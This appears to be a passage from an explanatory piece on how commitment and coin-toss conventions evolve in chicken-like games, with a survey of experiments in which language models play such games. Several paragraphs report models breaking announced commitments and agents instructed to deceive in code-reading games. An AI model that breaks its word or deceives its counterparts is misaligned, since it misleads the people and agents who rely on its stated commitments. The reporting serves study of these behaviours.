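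If proposers yield when a toss is refused, committed agents refuse every toss and take 4 from each proposer. They end up as about half the population, as they did when causal agents had a convention. If a proposer has bound itself to insist, a committed agent gets −2 from it. Such proposers spread among causal agents who accept tosses but never offer them, because these causal agents still clash in a quarter of their meetings with each other. The population settles at 95% proposers and 5% causal agents, with everyone earning about 1.95. A committed newcomer averages −1.7 and dies out.

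The proposers are themselves committed agents, since they insist against anyone who refuses a toss, but two of them never clash if they accept the same toss. If some accept only an even toss and others accept only one weighted in their favour, the two groups clash just as agents with different ideas of fairness do. Proposers also have to arrive before unconditional commitment becomes common, because they can spread from small numbers among causal agents only if less than 30% of the population is unconditionally committed. In the mix of 60% committed and 40% causal agents, the first proposer averages −0.5 while everyone else averages 0.4.

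When payoffs can be transferred, a payment can replace a toss. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms choosing between a more and a less profitable technology. Both want the more profitable one, but they compete too closely if they choose the same one. This is much like chicken, except that the firms also do badly if both choose the less profitable technology.

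A proposer in this model offers to adopt one technology if the other firm adopts the alternative, with a payment to make up the difference in profit. If the other firm refuses, the proposer chooses the more profitable technology. With the bridge payoffs and a fee of 0.1, a driver who wants to go first would pay the other 1.95, leaving each with 1.95. Ogbo and colleagues found that such deals become very common when competition is severe and arranging them costs little.

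*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) has a third party arrange deals. When both players join, they share the fee, so neither can benefit from a deal and leave the whole fee to the other. The model also includes players who join, take the better role and never pay the compensation. These players gain by breaking the deal, whereas the loser of a coin toss does not, so the third party has to deter them.

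### Experiments with language models

No experiment yet seems to have had language models play chicken in a population that changes with their success. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but its pool of models is fixed. The pool has ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and each pairing played 300 single-round games of chicken.

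The Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters insisted in 96% of rounds and had the lowest average score, 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters never insisted and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. The 8-billion model was in effect a committed agent whose opponents couldn't recognise it, because the models knew only about the current round. Its low score also depends on this particular pool, since insisting would score better if selection removed the other models that often insist. The pool contained no very large models, so the results are weak evidence of how the most capable systems would play.

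*NetworkGames* (2025) gave language-model agents different personalities and had them play the same kind of game. Their average cooperation rate was 0.528. When 50 agents played on networks for 20 rounds, they cooperated most on regular networks, where every agent has the same number of neighbours. The agents' strategies did not spread or die out according to their payoffs.

Language models often break their promises. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke commitments they had announced. One of its games was the volunteer's dilemma, which is similar to chicken but has several players. Everyone benefits if somebody volunteers, but each player would rather someone else did. Over ten rounds among agents using the same model, a GPT model broke 29% of its commitments, a Claude model 62% and a Llama model 66%. A causal agent at the bridge would have little reason to yield to an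 announcement from a model like these, unless something besides the model's word enforced the commitment.

Source code would be better evidence of a commitment than an announcement. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could tell from a program's code if it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. They also had agents write programs that could read each other's code, and told some to deceive where it would help. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The researchers also studied how these types fare in an evolving population, but in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins.

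*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also let the population change. In one tournament, two language models competed with ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each contestant began with two copies. By the fourth phase, win-stay-lose-shift had five copies and random play had none, while each language model still had two.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a social dilemma, and these strategies then competed in populations of 12. Some populations started with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. When most players were aggressive, an aggressive strategy was the best response, which made aggression more likely to take over completely. In chicken, insisting works least well when most others insist, so this result doesn't carry over to the bridge.
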